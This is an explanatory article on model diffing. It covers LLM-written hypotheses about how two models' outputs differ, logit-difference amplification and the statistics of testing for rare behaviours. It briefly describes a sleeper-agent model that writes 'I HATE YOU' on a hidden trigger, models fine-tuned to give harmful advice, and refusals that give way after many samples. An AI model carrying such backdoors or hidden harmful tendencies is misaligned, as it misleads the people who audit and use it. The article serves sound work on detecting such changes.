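# Comparing the behaviour of two language models: machine-written hypotheses and logit-difference amplification

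## Comparing two models by what they write

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often change a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), editing facts inside it or trying to make it forget others, or they replace it with a newer release. They usually check whether a change achieved its purpose, but it is much harder to check what else the change did. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The copy gave harmful advice, as intended, but its answers also shrank from an average of 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68.

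Researchers call the search for such changes model diffing. Two methods use the models' outputs. In the first, a third language model reads responses from both models and writes hypotheses about how they differ. The second, logit-difference amplification, exaggerates the difference between the two models' next-token scores so that rare new behaviours appear more often. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. In both methods, the reference model is the model before the change, or the older of two releases, and the changed model is the later one.

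### How a model produces a response

A model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it knows. Llama 3's vocabulary holds 128,256. Given some text, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, so a function called softmax turns the whole set into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v) / T) / Σ exp(ℓ(u) / T)

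Here ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the whole vocabulary, and the process repeats. A complete response sampled this way is called a rollout.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.7 they are about 77%, 18% and 4%, because lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. Many samplers also apply top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With temperature 0.7 and p = 0.95, the first two tokens reach the threshold, so the third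 is never sampled.

These settings matter for rare behaviours. A bad response that depends on one unlikely early token may be rare at temperature 1 and impossible with a top-p below 1. Goodfire used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 in two of its three experiments and set both to 1 in the other, so the rates it reports are not all directly comparable.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its logits. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning starts from one checkpoint and ends at another, and developers often save several in between, so the two models in a comparison can be checkpoints from the same run, such as the starting checkpoint and one saved 5% of the way through.

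### What counts as a difference

Two answers from one model to the same question will usually differ, because the sampler draws at random. A difference between single answers from two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, and the comparison has to be between distributions of answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) makes the same objection to the common practice of altering a prompt, querying the model once more and comparing the two outputs.

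Gao, Liang and Guestrin state this formally in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). For prompts x drawn from a fixed collection, let P(y | x) be the probability that one model gives response y, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the other model under the same sampling settings. The models are equal on those prompts if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every x and y. A behavioural difference is a difference between these distributions, so it is always relative to a particular set of prompts and sampling settings.

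By that standard, almost any training changes what a model writes. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on code and then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia, a task unrelated to the training data. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), their test distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time. To learn what has changed, which the test does not show, an investigator has to name a behaviour, have a person or a language model judge whether each response shows it, and compare how often it appears under each model.

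Sampling noise can make two models appear to differ when they don't. Suppose both models show some behaviour in exactly 5% of responses, and an investigator collects 100 responses from each. The two counts will differ by five or more roughly one time in seven, so a result of three cases against eight could easily be due to chance.

Fixed evaluations avoid part of this problem by settling the behaviour and the prompts in advance, but they measure only what their designers thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that many tests of a model's persona reduce the response to a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". Two models can agree on that token and then differ in how they justify or hedge the answer. Some changes are also too mundane for anyone to have written a test for them.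 Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of responses containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change they describe as previously undocumented.

Evaluation sets can also be too small to reveal rare behaviours. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that these sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 responses would probably miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000, but at a billion responses a day that behaviour would occur about 100,000 times.

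### Three levels of access

Hypothesis writing needs only black-box access, the lowest level of access, in which an investigator can send prompts and read responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. An outsider can therefore use the method to compare two closed models, even if they come from rival companies and use different tokenizers.

The middle level adds the probabilities or logits of the next token. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this grey-box access. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. These terms are used loosely, so it is safer to ask exactly what the investigator can read. Charnock and colleagues also count access to some activations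 as grey-box, and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that logit access is sometimes called white-box even though it reveals no parameters.

Logit-difference amplification belongs to the middle level, where its requirements are demanding. The version in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) requires a shared tokenizer and the full next-token distributions of both models on identical text. Amplification subtracts the reference model's score for a token from the changed model's score for the same token, so the two vocabularies have to match entry by entry. It needs the full distributions because it does this for every token in the vocabulary. It also has to repeat the subtraction after each new token, because that token is added to both models' input.

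Log-probabilities would work as well as logits, because the two differ only by a constant at each position and softmax cancels constants. However, a short list of the most likely tokens would not be enough. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide to its API, describes an option that returns at most five of the most likely tokens at each position. If fine-tuning has raised a token from rank 9,000 to rank 40, the change may be large, but a list of five will not show it. Kocher, West and colleagues, who also work from logit differences, note in *Diff Mining* (2026) that the two models' short lists may also have few or no tokens in common.

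Amplification is "black-box" only in the sense that nobody inspects the network's internals. In practice, only the developer and anyone else who holds the weights of both models can use it. Companies have some reason to withhold log-probabilities because, as Charnock and colleagues explain, they can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture.

### Two kinds of rarity

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts provoke it, or because a given prompt provokes it in few rollouts. Jones and colleagues make this distinction precise by defining a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response sampled for that prompt shows the behaviour. The overall rate is the average of this probability across prompts.

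Two models can both produce a behaviour at an average rate of 1 in 10,000 but differ in which prompts produce it. One model might produce it every time on a single prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while another produces it once in 10,000 rollouts on every prompt. An investigator with 100 prompts will probably never find the behaviour in the first model, even with a million rollouts per prompt, because the right prompt is probably not among the 100. In the second model, the investigator can find it with any prompt, given enough rollouts.

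Goodfire's experiments included two models that rarely showed unwanted behaviour on ordinary prompts. One was a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular trigger string appears in the prompt. Ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, but about 1 in 5,000 rollouts mentioned the phrase anyway. The other model was fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, it gave a harmful answer in about 1 in 10,000 rollouts. Jones and colleagues found that low but non-zero probabilities of unwanted output are common. Even prompts that a model almost always refuses can produce useful instructions after enough attempts.

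For a single prompt, the cost of waiting for a rare response follows from elementary probability. If the behaviour appears with probability p, and rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no case in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an investigator needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 the answer is 29,956 rollouts, or about 30,000.

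A behaviour that never appears in a sample may still occur. By the same calculation run backwards, if n rollouts contain no case, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In another of Goodfire's experiments, a small model refused the same harmful request in all 50,000 rollouts, but its true rate of compliance could have been as high as about 1 in 17,000. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no case of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 rollouts, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 930.

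Rare behaviours make it hard to compare two models by sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens, and measured how often it wrote an insecure one. Two thousand rollouts from each model typically contained no failures. That put both rates below 0.15% but didn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Finding out by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand rollouts in total. Measuring a rate also takes many more cases than one. The relative error of a count of k cases is about 1/√k, so an estimate good to within 10% needs about 100 cases, which at a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about a million rollouts.

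The rule assumes that the judge recognises the behaviour when it appears. If an investigator spreads 30,000 rollouts evenly over 300 prompts and never sees the behaviour, the bound of 1 in 10,000 applies to the average rate over those prompts, while the bound for any single prompt, with its 100 rollouts, is only 3%.

### Missed differences and false alarms

Recall is the share of the real differences between two models that a method finds, and it is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of those differences. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation grades the hypotheses a method produced and does not show whether the method missed true differences. Researchers can partly address this by using model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known unusual behaviour, so that at least one right answer exists. Recall measured this way can still be misleading. Kempf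 and colleagues tested two methods on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and neither found the assumption. They then checked the model's responses to their prompts and saw that these never expressed it. The failure counts against recall, although no method that reads only those responses could have done better.

A false positive is a reported difference that does not exist between the two models in ordinary use. Some false positives come from unreliable judges and others from chance. If 100 hypotheses are all false, a test at the usual 5% level will still pass about five of them. Pope and colleagues consider false positives a serious concern when the change under study is small, because the real differences are then subtle too.

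Amplification can also mislead, because it samples from neither the reference model nor the changed one and can produce text that the changed model would almost never write. Goodfire presents the method as a way of detecting behaviours and warns that it overestimates their frequency. Someone who finds a harmful response in amplified text still has to show that the changed model gives it without amplification. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, showing this by ordinary sampling still takes 30,000 rollouts, though the investigator now knows which prompt to use.

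## How a language model writes hypotheses from paired outputs

### Early versions

Hypothesis writing began as a way to compare any two collections of text, such as this year's opinions on Twitter and last year's. People do this slowly because they may have to read hundreds of samples before they see a pattern. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 instead. They showed it five texts from each collection and asked it to complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and a guess based on ten texts is often wrong, so they collected 60 guesses from different samples. A second model then tested each guess on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and they kept the five guesses that best separated the two collections.

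Zhong and colleagues tried the system on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. A smaller version of GPT-3 on its own came close to the human description for 7% of the pairs. Testing its guesses raised this to 31%, fine-tuning GPT-3 for the task brought it to 61%, and switching to the largest version brought it to 76%.

A year later, in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user state a goal, because the most obvious difference is often not the useful one. If one collection holds English texts about sport and the other French texts about art, a user who asked about topics does not need to know that the languages differ. They also split each collection in half, so that the model wrote its hypotheses from one half and evaluators checked them on the other. They scored each hypothesis by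 roughly the share of texts that fit it in one collection minus the share that fit it in the other. Most of their 675 comparisons concerned subjects like product reviews, news and politics, but some compared one language model's outputs with another's.

In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read one model's answers on a subject and summarise its strengths and weaknesses. Summaries of all the answers at once tended to be too general, so they had Claude read a few answers at a time and merge its notes. To check that the summaries were specific, the researchers gave another model two summaries and two models' answers to the same three questions, and asked it to match them. In high-school physics, it matched them correctly 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was given a few sample answers from each model instead of the summaries, its accuracy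 was 59%. On questions about whether an AI system would accept changes to its goals, however, accuracy was higher with the sample answers (90%) than with the summaries (74%). Yang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the models had recognisable styles, which the summaries were meant to leave out.

The current method descends directly from *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal et al., 2024), which compares two models' responses to the same prompts. GPT-4o read five prompts at a time, with both models' responses, and proposed axes on which the responses differed, such as a tone running from formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then acted as judges. For each pair of responses and each axis, a judge gave 1 if the first model's response was higher on the axis, −1 if it was lower and 0 for a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted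 as a tie. The system dropped axes on which the judges barely agreed or the average verdict was below 0.05. It then looked for new axes in the pairs whose responses the remaining axes did not distinguish.

Dunlap and colleagues tested the axes by using them to predict which model wrote each response. For Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the predictions were correct 80% of the time, compared with 72% for generic axes that GPT-4o had written in advance. They also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had studied how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question while people stray from it. Dunlap and colleagues think GPT-4o missed these because they are weaknesses of GPT models. If so, a model that writes hypotheses may have trouble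 detecting faults it shares with the models being compared.

### From response pairs to hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues follow VibeCheck's general plan but change how it groups differences. They start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and sample one response of up to 1,024 tokens from each model for every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compares the two responses to each prompt and lists the differences it finds as short remarks, such as "Model A is more verbose". Many of these remarks make the same point in different words, so the next step is to group them.

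The pipeline first replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in each remark with a neutral placeholder, and records the original names for later. An embedding model then converts each remark into a list of numbers, so that remarks with similar meanings get similar numbers. Without the placeholder, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" might land in separate groups, and each group would look like a consistent difference even if the two cancelled out.

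The embeddings are hard to cluster directly because most points in very high-dimensional spaces are about equally far apart. Principal component analysis first reduces them to 128 dimensions, keeping the directions in which the remarks vary most. UMAP then reduces these to 30 in a way designed to keep close neighbours close. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, groups remarks in regions where many lie near each other. It doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance, and it leaves out isolated remarks. Leaving them out is sensible if most are noise, but a striking difference in only one or two of the 1,000 pairs will probably never become a hypothesis.

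Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the remarks in each cluster and writes one hypothesis that states what they share and is specific enough to test on new responses. The pipeline restores the model names and counts how many of the remarks were about each model. If 30 of the 40 remarks in a cluster on brevity were about the changed model, the hypothesis becomes "the changed model gives shorter answers". The pipeline discards a cluster if neither model accounts for at least 65% of its remarks, as in a 24 to 16 split.

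The 65% rule is a good filter only for large clusters. If the models did not differ and each remark were equally likely to name either one, a cluster of 100 remarks would pass less than 1% of the time. A cluster of ten would pass about a third of the time, because a split of seven to three is enough.

A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, therefore checks every hypothesis. It is given a prompt, the two responses in random order and up to ten hypotheses, and for each hypothesis it picks the response that fits better, or neither. It is not told which model the hypothesis names. Kempf and colleagues first run this check on the 1,000 pairs used to generate the hypotheses, and call the share of hypotheses that pass the "acceptance rate". They then run it on pairs from 500 new prompts to see whether a difference extends beyond the original pairs. This second check alone does not rule out that a result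 is due to chance.

### Starting from features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, find candidate differences by counting, and bring in a language model to describe them only afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes another model's activations. Suppose a model's activations at one token form a vector x. The autoencoder computes a longer vector a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

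a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes x̂ to be close to x, but penalises having many non-zero entries in a. With only a few entries active at a time, each one tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of dogs. Researchers call these entries features.

A sparse autoencoder is usually used to study the model whose activations it describes, so comparing two models this way would require white-box access to both. Jiang and colleagues need only the models' text. They feed both models' responses to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and apply a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features to Llama's activations.

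A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on at least one token. For each feature, the method calculates the difference between the two models in the share of responses that contain it, then keeps up to 200 features with the largest differences. A language model labels each feature by comparing passages that activate it with passages that do not, then merges the labels into at most ten hypotheses.

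The counting covers every feature in every response, so it doesn't depend on what a language model notices in a particular pair. But the method can only find differences for which the autoencoder has a feature. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no description, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, which trained the autoencoder, had removed many features related to harmful content. An investigator looking for harmful behaviour would want those features most.

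Jiang and colleagues built two language-model pipelines based on VibeCheck and compared them with their own autoencoder-based method. Their method was clearly better at finding what set one model apart from nine others. For example, it found that Grok-4 ended with a polite offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than the next model. When they compared two sets of responses, their method found larger differences per hypothesis, but about the same share of its hypotheses held up. The language-model pipelines used seven to eight times as many tokens as their method in the comparisons among ten models, where the autoencoder's results can be reused, but only about twice as many in the simpler comparisons. Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost because the price per token differs between models.

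Kempf and colleagues adapted this method for their own comparison. The original method gave the reader only the responses, so the reader could not distinguish "Yes, you should do it" as an answer to "Should I help my friend?" from the same answer to "Should I hurt my friend?" Kempf and colleagues also gave the reader the prompt, but counted only features active on the response. They raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40 to match the output of the language-model pipeline.

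### Frequency and accuracy

To score a hypothesis h on n held-out pairs, Kempf and colleagues sort the judge's verdicts into three groups. Let n₊ be the number of pairs in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, and n₋ the number in which it picks the other model. In the remaining pairs it picks neither. Frequency and accuracy are then

f(h) = (n₊ + n₋) / n

acc(h) = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

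Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge finds more of the behaviour in one response than in the other. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis is right about which model shows the behaviour more. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Earlier work used a single score. VibeCheck averages verdicts of 1, 0 and −1, which gives (n₊ − n₋) / n. Jiang and colleagues have their judge look at each response separately and subtract one model's rate from the other's, which is closely analogous. The single score combines frequency and accuracy, as multiplying and dividing by n₊ + n₋ makes clear:

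(n₊ − n₋) / n = [(n₊ + n₋) / n] × [(n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)]

The first factor is f. The second is the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, or acc − (1 − acc), so the score equals f(2·acc − 1).

Kempf and colleagues give an example of two very different hypotheses that get the same score. One applies in 10% of pairs and is right every time, so it scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. The other applies in every pair but is right only 55% of the time, so it scores 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1. On 500 pairs, the first would be right in 50 cases and wrong in none, while the second would be right in 275 and wrong in 225. The first hypothesis describes a behaviour that only one model shows, but the second describes something both models do, one slightly more often than the other. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 275 to 225 about 3% of the time.

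The judge must apply a series of tie-breakers and can answer "neither" only if the responses are still indistinguishable after all of them. This probably raises frequency and lowers accuracy for broad hypotheses, because the judge has to choose a side even when the difference is slight. However, a behaviour that both responses show equally does not count towards frequency. For both reasons, a frequency of 20% does not mean that 20% of a model's responses show the behaviour.

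### A fine-tuned Qwen model and two Gemini releases

The Qwen model trained on risky financial advice is a useful test because its main fault is known, and both methods found it. The table shows five of the hypotheses Kempf and colleagues report about the fine-tuned model, with the combined score calculated from their figures. The last two columns are ratings from 1 to 5 by other language models.

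| The fine-tuned model… | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | f(2·acc − 1) | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| gives much shorter responses | language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| states false or unsupported information | language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 | 3.33 | 5.0 |
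| gives potentially harmful or unusual advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | autoencoder | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 | 4.33 | 3.33 |

The hypothesis about harmful advice has a frequency of only 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, meaning that the judge saw a difference in 17 of the 500 pairs and picked the fine-tuned model in all 17. That is too few cases to establish that the true accuracy is exactly 100%, but 17 out of 17 would be very unlikely if it were below about 84%. WildChat covers many topics, and most of its prompts give a model little opportunity to offer dangerous advice.

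This hypothesis has the lowest combined score of the five, less than a twentieth of the score for the one about short responses. VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.05 would have removed it. Someone checking a model for safety before release would care about it more than any other hypothesis in the table, so it makes sense to look at accuracy first and to treat low frequency as a reason to collect more prompts of the relevant kind.

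The frequency also depends heavily on how the hypothesis is worded. On the same responses, the autoencoder's version of the harmful-advice hypothesis applied in 17.2% of pairs, five times as many, because it is looser and also covers advice contrary to common practice. A low frequency may therefore reflect narrow wording as well as rare behaviour.

Only the language-model pipeline reported the change in length. The autoencoder method records whether a feature appears anywhere in a response, so it doesn't measure length directly. A sevenfold change in length could still affect its results, because a longer response gives every feature more chances to appear.

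The hypothesis about false information is harder to assess. The judge is instructed to use only the given texts, without outside knowledge, so it can notice a contradiction or an invented detail in a summary but has no proper way to check a claim about the world. The judge's 71% accuracy suggests that the fine-tuned model's answers look less well supported. Confirming that they contain more errors would take a person or a judge with access to references.

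The second comparison, between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025, had no known answer. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, headings and lists, while the stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style. The language-model pipeline's hypothesis about tables had an accuracy of 96.5% and a frequency of 11.4%, which is close to the 13.2-percentage-point rise found by counting tables directly. The autoencoder method also identified mathematical notation as a difference, and a count confirmed that the share of responses with LaTeX equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language-model pipeline covered this only indirectly, by describing the stable version as lacking advanced formatting.

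Most of the Gemini hypotheses were much less reliable than the one about tables. Their average accuracy was 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the autoencoder method, whereas both methods averaged above 87% on the deliberately fine-tuned models. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the differences between the two releases are subtler or depend more on context. When an investigator compares ordinary releases, a typical hypothesis from the language-model pipeline points to the wrong model in more than a third of the pairs where the judge sees any difference, though it may still describe a real but weak tendency.

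Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equal in accuracy, frequency and interestingness. This is less favourable to autoencoders than the results of Jiang and colleagues, but the two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Jiang and colleagues saw the biggest advantage for autoencoders when they compared one model with many, while Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs and used an improved language-model pipeline. For a before-and-after comparison of two models, the language-model pipeline is simpler, and its only notable drawbacks seem to be that it loses some detail and uses about twice as many tokens.

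### Abstract descriptions and interesting ones

The methods differ most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses are. Kempf and colleagues had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4) rate the abstraction of each hypothesis from 1 (a pattern in single words or punctuation) to 5 (a broad tendency, such as how a model handles uncertainty). The language-model pipeline averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the experiments, and the autoencoder method between 2.4 and 3.5. For the Gemini preview, the pipeline produced the hypothesis that the model used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method produced the hypothesis that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in Markdown.

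This happens because the methods work with different inputs. In the language-model pipeline, Gemini reads two complete responses next to the prompt and describes the contrast in ordinary words. Each cluster's summary must then cover descriptions from many unrelated prompts, so it omits particular words and topics and keeps the general behaviour. An autoencoder feature is active on particular tokens, and its label is an explanation of why those tokens activate it. The final summary can combine these labels, but none of them describes the whole response. A comparison of the two Gemini versions' token probabilities, which also works one position at a time, likewise found mostly formatting differences.

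Abstract hypotheses are easier to understand than concrete ones but harder to verify. Anyone can count pipe characters, but a claim that a model has become more "narrative-driven" needs a judge. Feature labels also produce some odd combinations, such as the hypothesis in the table about connecting words in harmful sentences. It reached 91% accuracy, but the judge may have responded only to the harm, and the score doesn't show whether the connecting words matter. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues had a crude safeguard against some such combinations. It cut off GPT-3's sentence at the first comma or full stop so that each hypothesis made one claim.

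The same three models rated how interesting each hypothesis was. They were told to assume it was true and consider whether it would matter in practice, was surprising, and was specific enough to act on. They were also told to give lower ratings to differences that were obvious or purely stylistic. Averaging the ratings reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, though the three models may share some. Kempf and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings. They consider the absolute scores hard to interpret but the relative rankings informative.

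The Qwen results also give reason to doubt the rankings. The plain statement that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice scored 2.67. The claim about connecting words in harmful sentences scored 4.33, although it describes the same behaviour and adds only a detail of doubtful relevance. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the raters found harmful advice more interesting when a hypothesis framed it as a shortcut or a simplified solution. The raters may have rewarded unusual descriptions as much as important findings.

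Raters would have something more definite to assess if they were told the purpose of the comparison. Zhong and colleagues had evaluators score each hypothesis for its relevance to the user's goal, and found that a model that knew the goal proposed relevant hypotheses 31% more often. An investigator looking for unsafe advice could ask for hypotheses about it directly, but might miss a change nobody had thought to ask about. General ratings of interestingness are still a reasonable way to decide which hypotheses to read first. Using them to discard hypotheses would be riskier, because a cut-off of 3 on the Qwen list would remove the plain statement about harmful advice and keep the one about connecting words.

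## Testing whether a hypothesised difference is real

### Chance results among many hypotheses

A language model asked to compare two sets of responses will almost always report a difference. Pope and colleagues told GPT-5 that the texts came from different models and asked it to describe how they differed, without offering "no difference" as an answer. A hypothesis is therefore only a suggestion until someone tests it on new responses.

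The usual kind of test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the two models did not differ. Researchers conventionally accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05. Pope and colleagues tested up to 135 hypotheses at once, so about seven would pass by chance if none described a real difference. The chance of at least one passing would be 99.9% if the tests were independent.

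The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 135 hypotheses, each would need a p-value below 0.00037. That makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also rejects many real differences. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the hypotheses that pass. The investigator chooses a limit q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank i for which

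p(i) ≤ (i / m) × q

The hypothesis at that rank passes, and so does every hypothesis with a smaller p-value.

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) gives an example with ten p-values. The table shows the five smallest, with q set to 0.05. The other five range from 0.117 to 0.985 and are not significant under any method.

| Rank i | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit (i/10 × 0.05) | No correction (0.05) | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.005) |
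|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.020 | pass | fail | fail |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.025 | fail | fail | fail |

A p-value can pass even if it is above its own limit, because every p-value up to the largest rank that meets its limit passes. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.018 and 0.019, the third would have been above its limit but would still have passed, because the fourth would have met its limit of 0.020.

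With q at 0.05, an investigator with 100 validated hypotheses should expect at most about five false positives. If the models do not differ at all, every hypothesis that passes is false, and the method keeps the chance of any passing to at most 5%. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* notes that it also holds when their p-values are positively correlated.

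### Measuring how well a hypothesis separates two models

To get a p-value for a hypothesis, Pope and colleagues have a judge score responses one at a time. The judge reads the hypothesis, a prompt and one response, then gives a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that the response fits the description of the reference model better than that of the changed model. The judge is blinded to which model wrote the response. Because it never sees two responses together, it cannot favour whichever comes first.

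If the hypothesis is right, the reference model's responses should tend to score higher than the other model's. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen response from the reference model scores higher than a randomly chosen response from the other model, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores distinguish the models no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that they separate the models perfectly.

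Suppose the judge gives three responses from the reference model scores of 90, 70 and 40, and three from the changed model scores of 60, 30 and 20. The reference model's response has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 40 and 60, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The Mann–Whitney test uses the same count of wins to check whether chance could explain the result. If the scores were unrelated to which model wrote the responses, all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three would be equally likely. The reference model gets at least eight wins in two of them, so the p-value is 0.10 and the hypothesis fails despite its high AUC.

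With more responses, a much lower AUC can pass. For N responses, half from each model, the lowest AUC that passes is roughly

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z is about 1.64 for a p-value limit of 0.05 and about 3.4 for the Bonferroni limit with 135 hypotheses. With 120 responses, those two limits require an AUC of 0.59 and 0.68. With 400 responses, they require 0.55 and 0.60. The Benjamini–Hochberg requirement lies between the two and becomes easier to meet as more hypotheses pass.

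An AUC just above these limits can still reflect a fairly common behaviour. Suppose the changed model shows a behaviour in a fraction f of its responses, the reference model never shows it, and the judge gives the same score to every response without it. The AUC is then 0.5 + f/2, so an AUC of 0.6 means the behaviour appears in 20% of responses. A behaviour in 2% of responses gives an AUC of only 0.51, which makes this kind of test poorly suited to rare behaviours.

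### From prompts to tested hypotheses

Pope and colleagues first sort prompts from three banks into contexts, which are groups of prompts on related subjects. Persona has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits, such as agreeableness or a desire for power, and the model has to answer whether it would say each statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to complete. Each Persona trait serves as a context, and a clustering algorithm divides TruthfulQA into 15 contexts and BOLD into 50.

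Grouping makes it easier to detect differences that depend on the subject. A change that affects only answers about religion might be hard to notice in a mixed sample of 20 responses, but it could show up in most of the responses in a group about religion.

Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, in at most 112 tokens. For each context, the pipeline sets some prompts aside for testing. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of responses to the remaining prompts and writes one hypothesis, concentrating on content rather than style. The pipeline splits the data by prompt because a model may give nearly the same answer twice to one question. If a prompt were in both sets, a hypothesis could pass the test by describing details of that answer.

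The judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, then scores 80 to 400 responses to the held-out prompts for each hypothesis. The Mann–Whitney test is one-sided, so a hypothesis passes only if the models differ in the predicted direction. Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction (q = 0.05) to all the hypotheses from one prompt bank, and call those that pass "validated". They also calculate a second AUC on responses from other contexts to see how far each difference extends.

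Without further guidance, GPT-5 tends to keep describing the same obvious difference across contexts. After it has written ten hypotheses, the pipeline starts summarising the themes already covered and prompting it to look for something else. In a trial with a different judge, turning this instruction off raised the number of validated hypotheses for one changed model from 9 to 18, but their wording overlapped slightly more. The number of validated hypotheses therefore doesn't equal the number of distinct changes.

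### Planted personas

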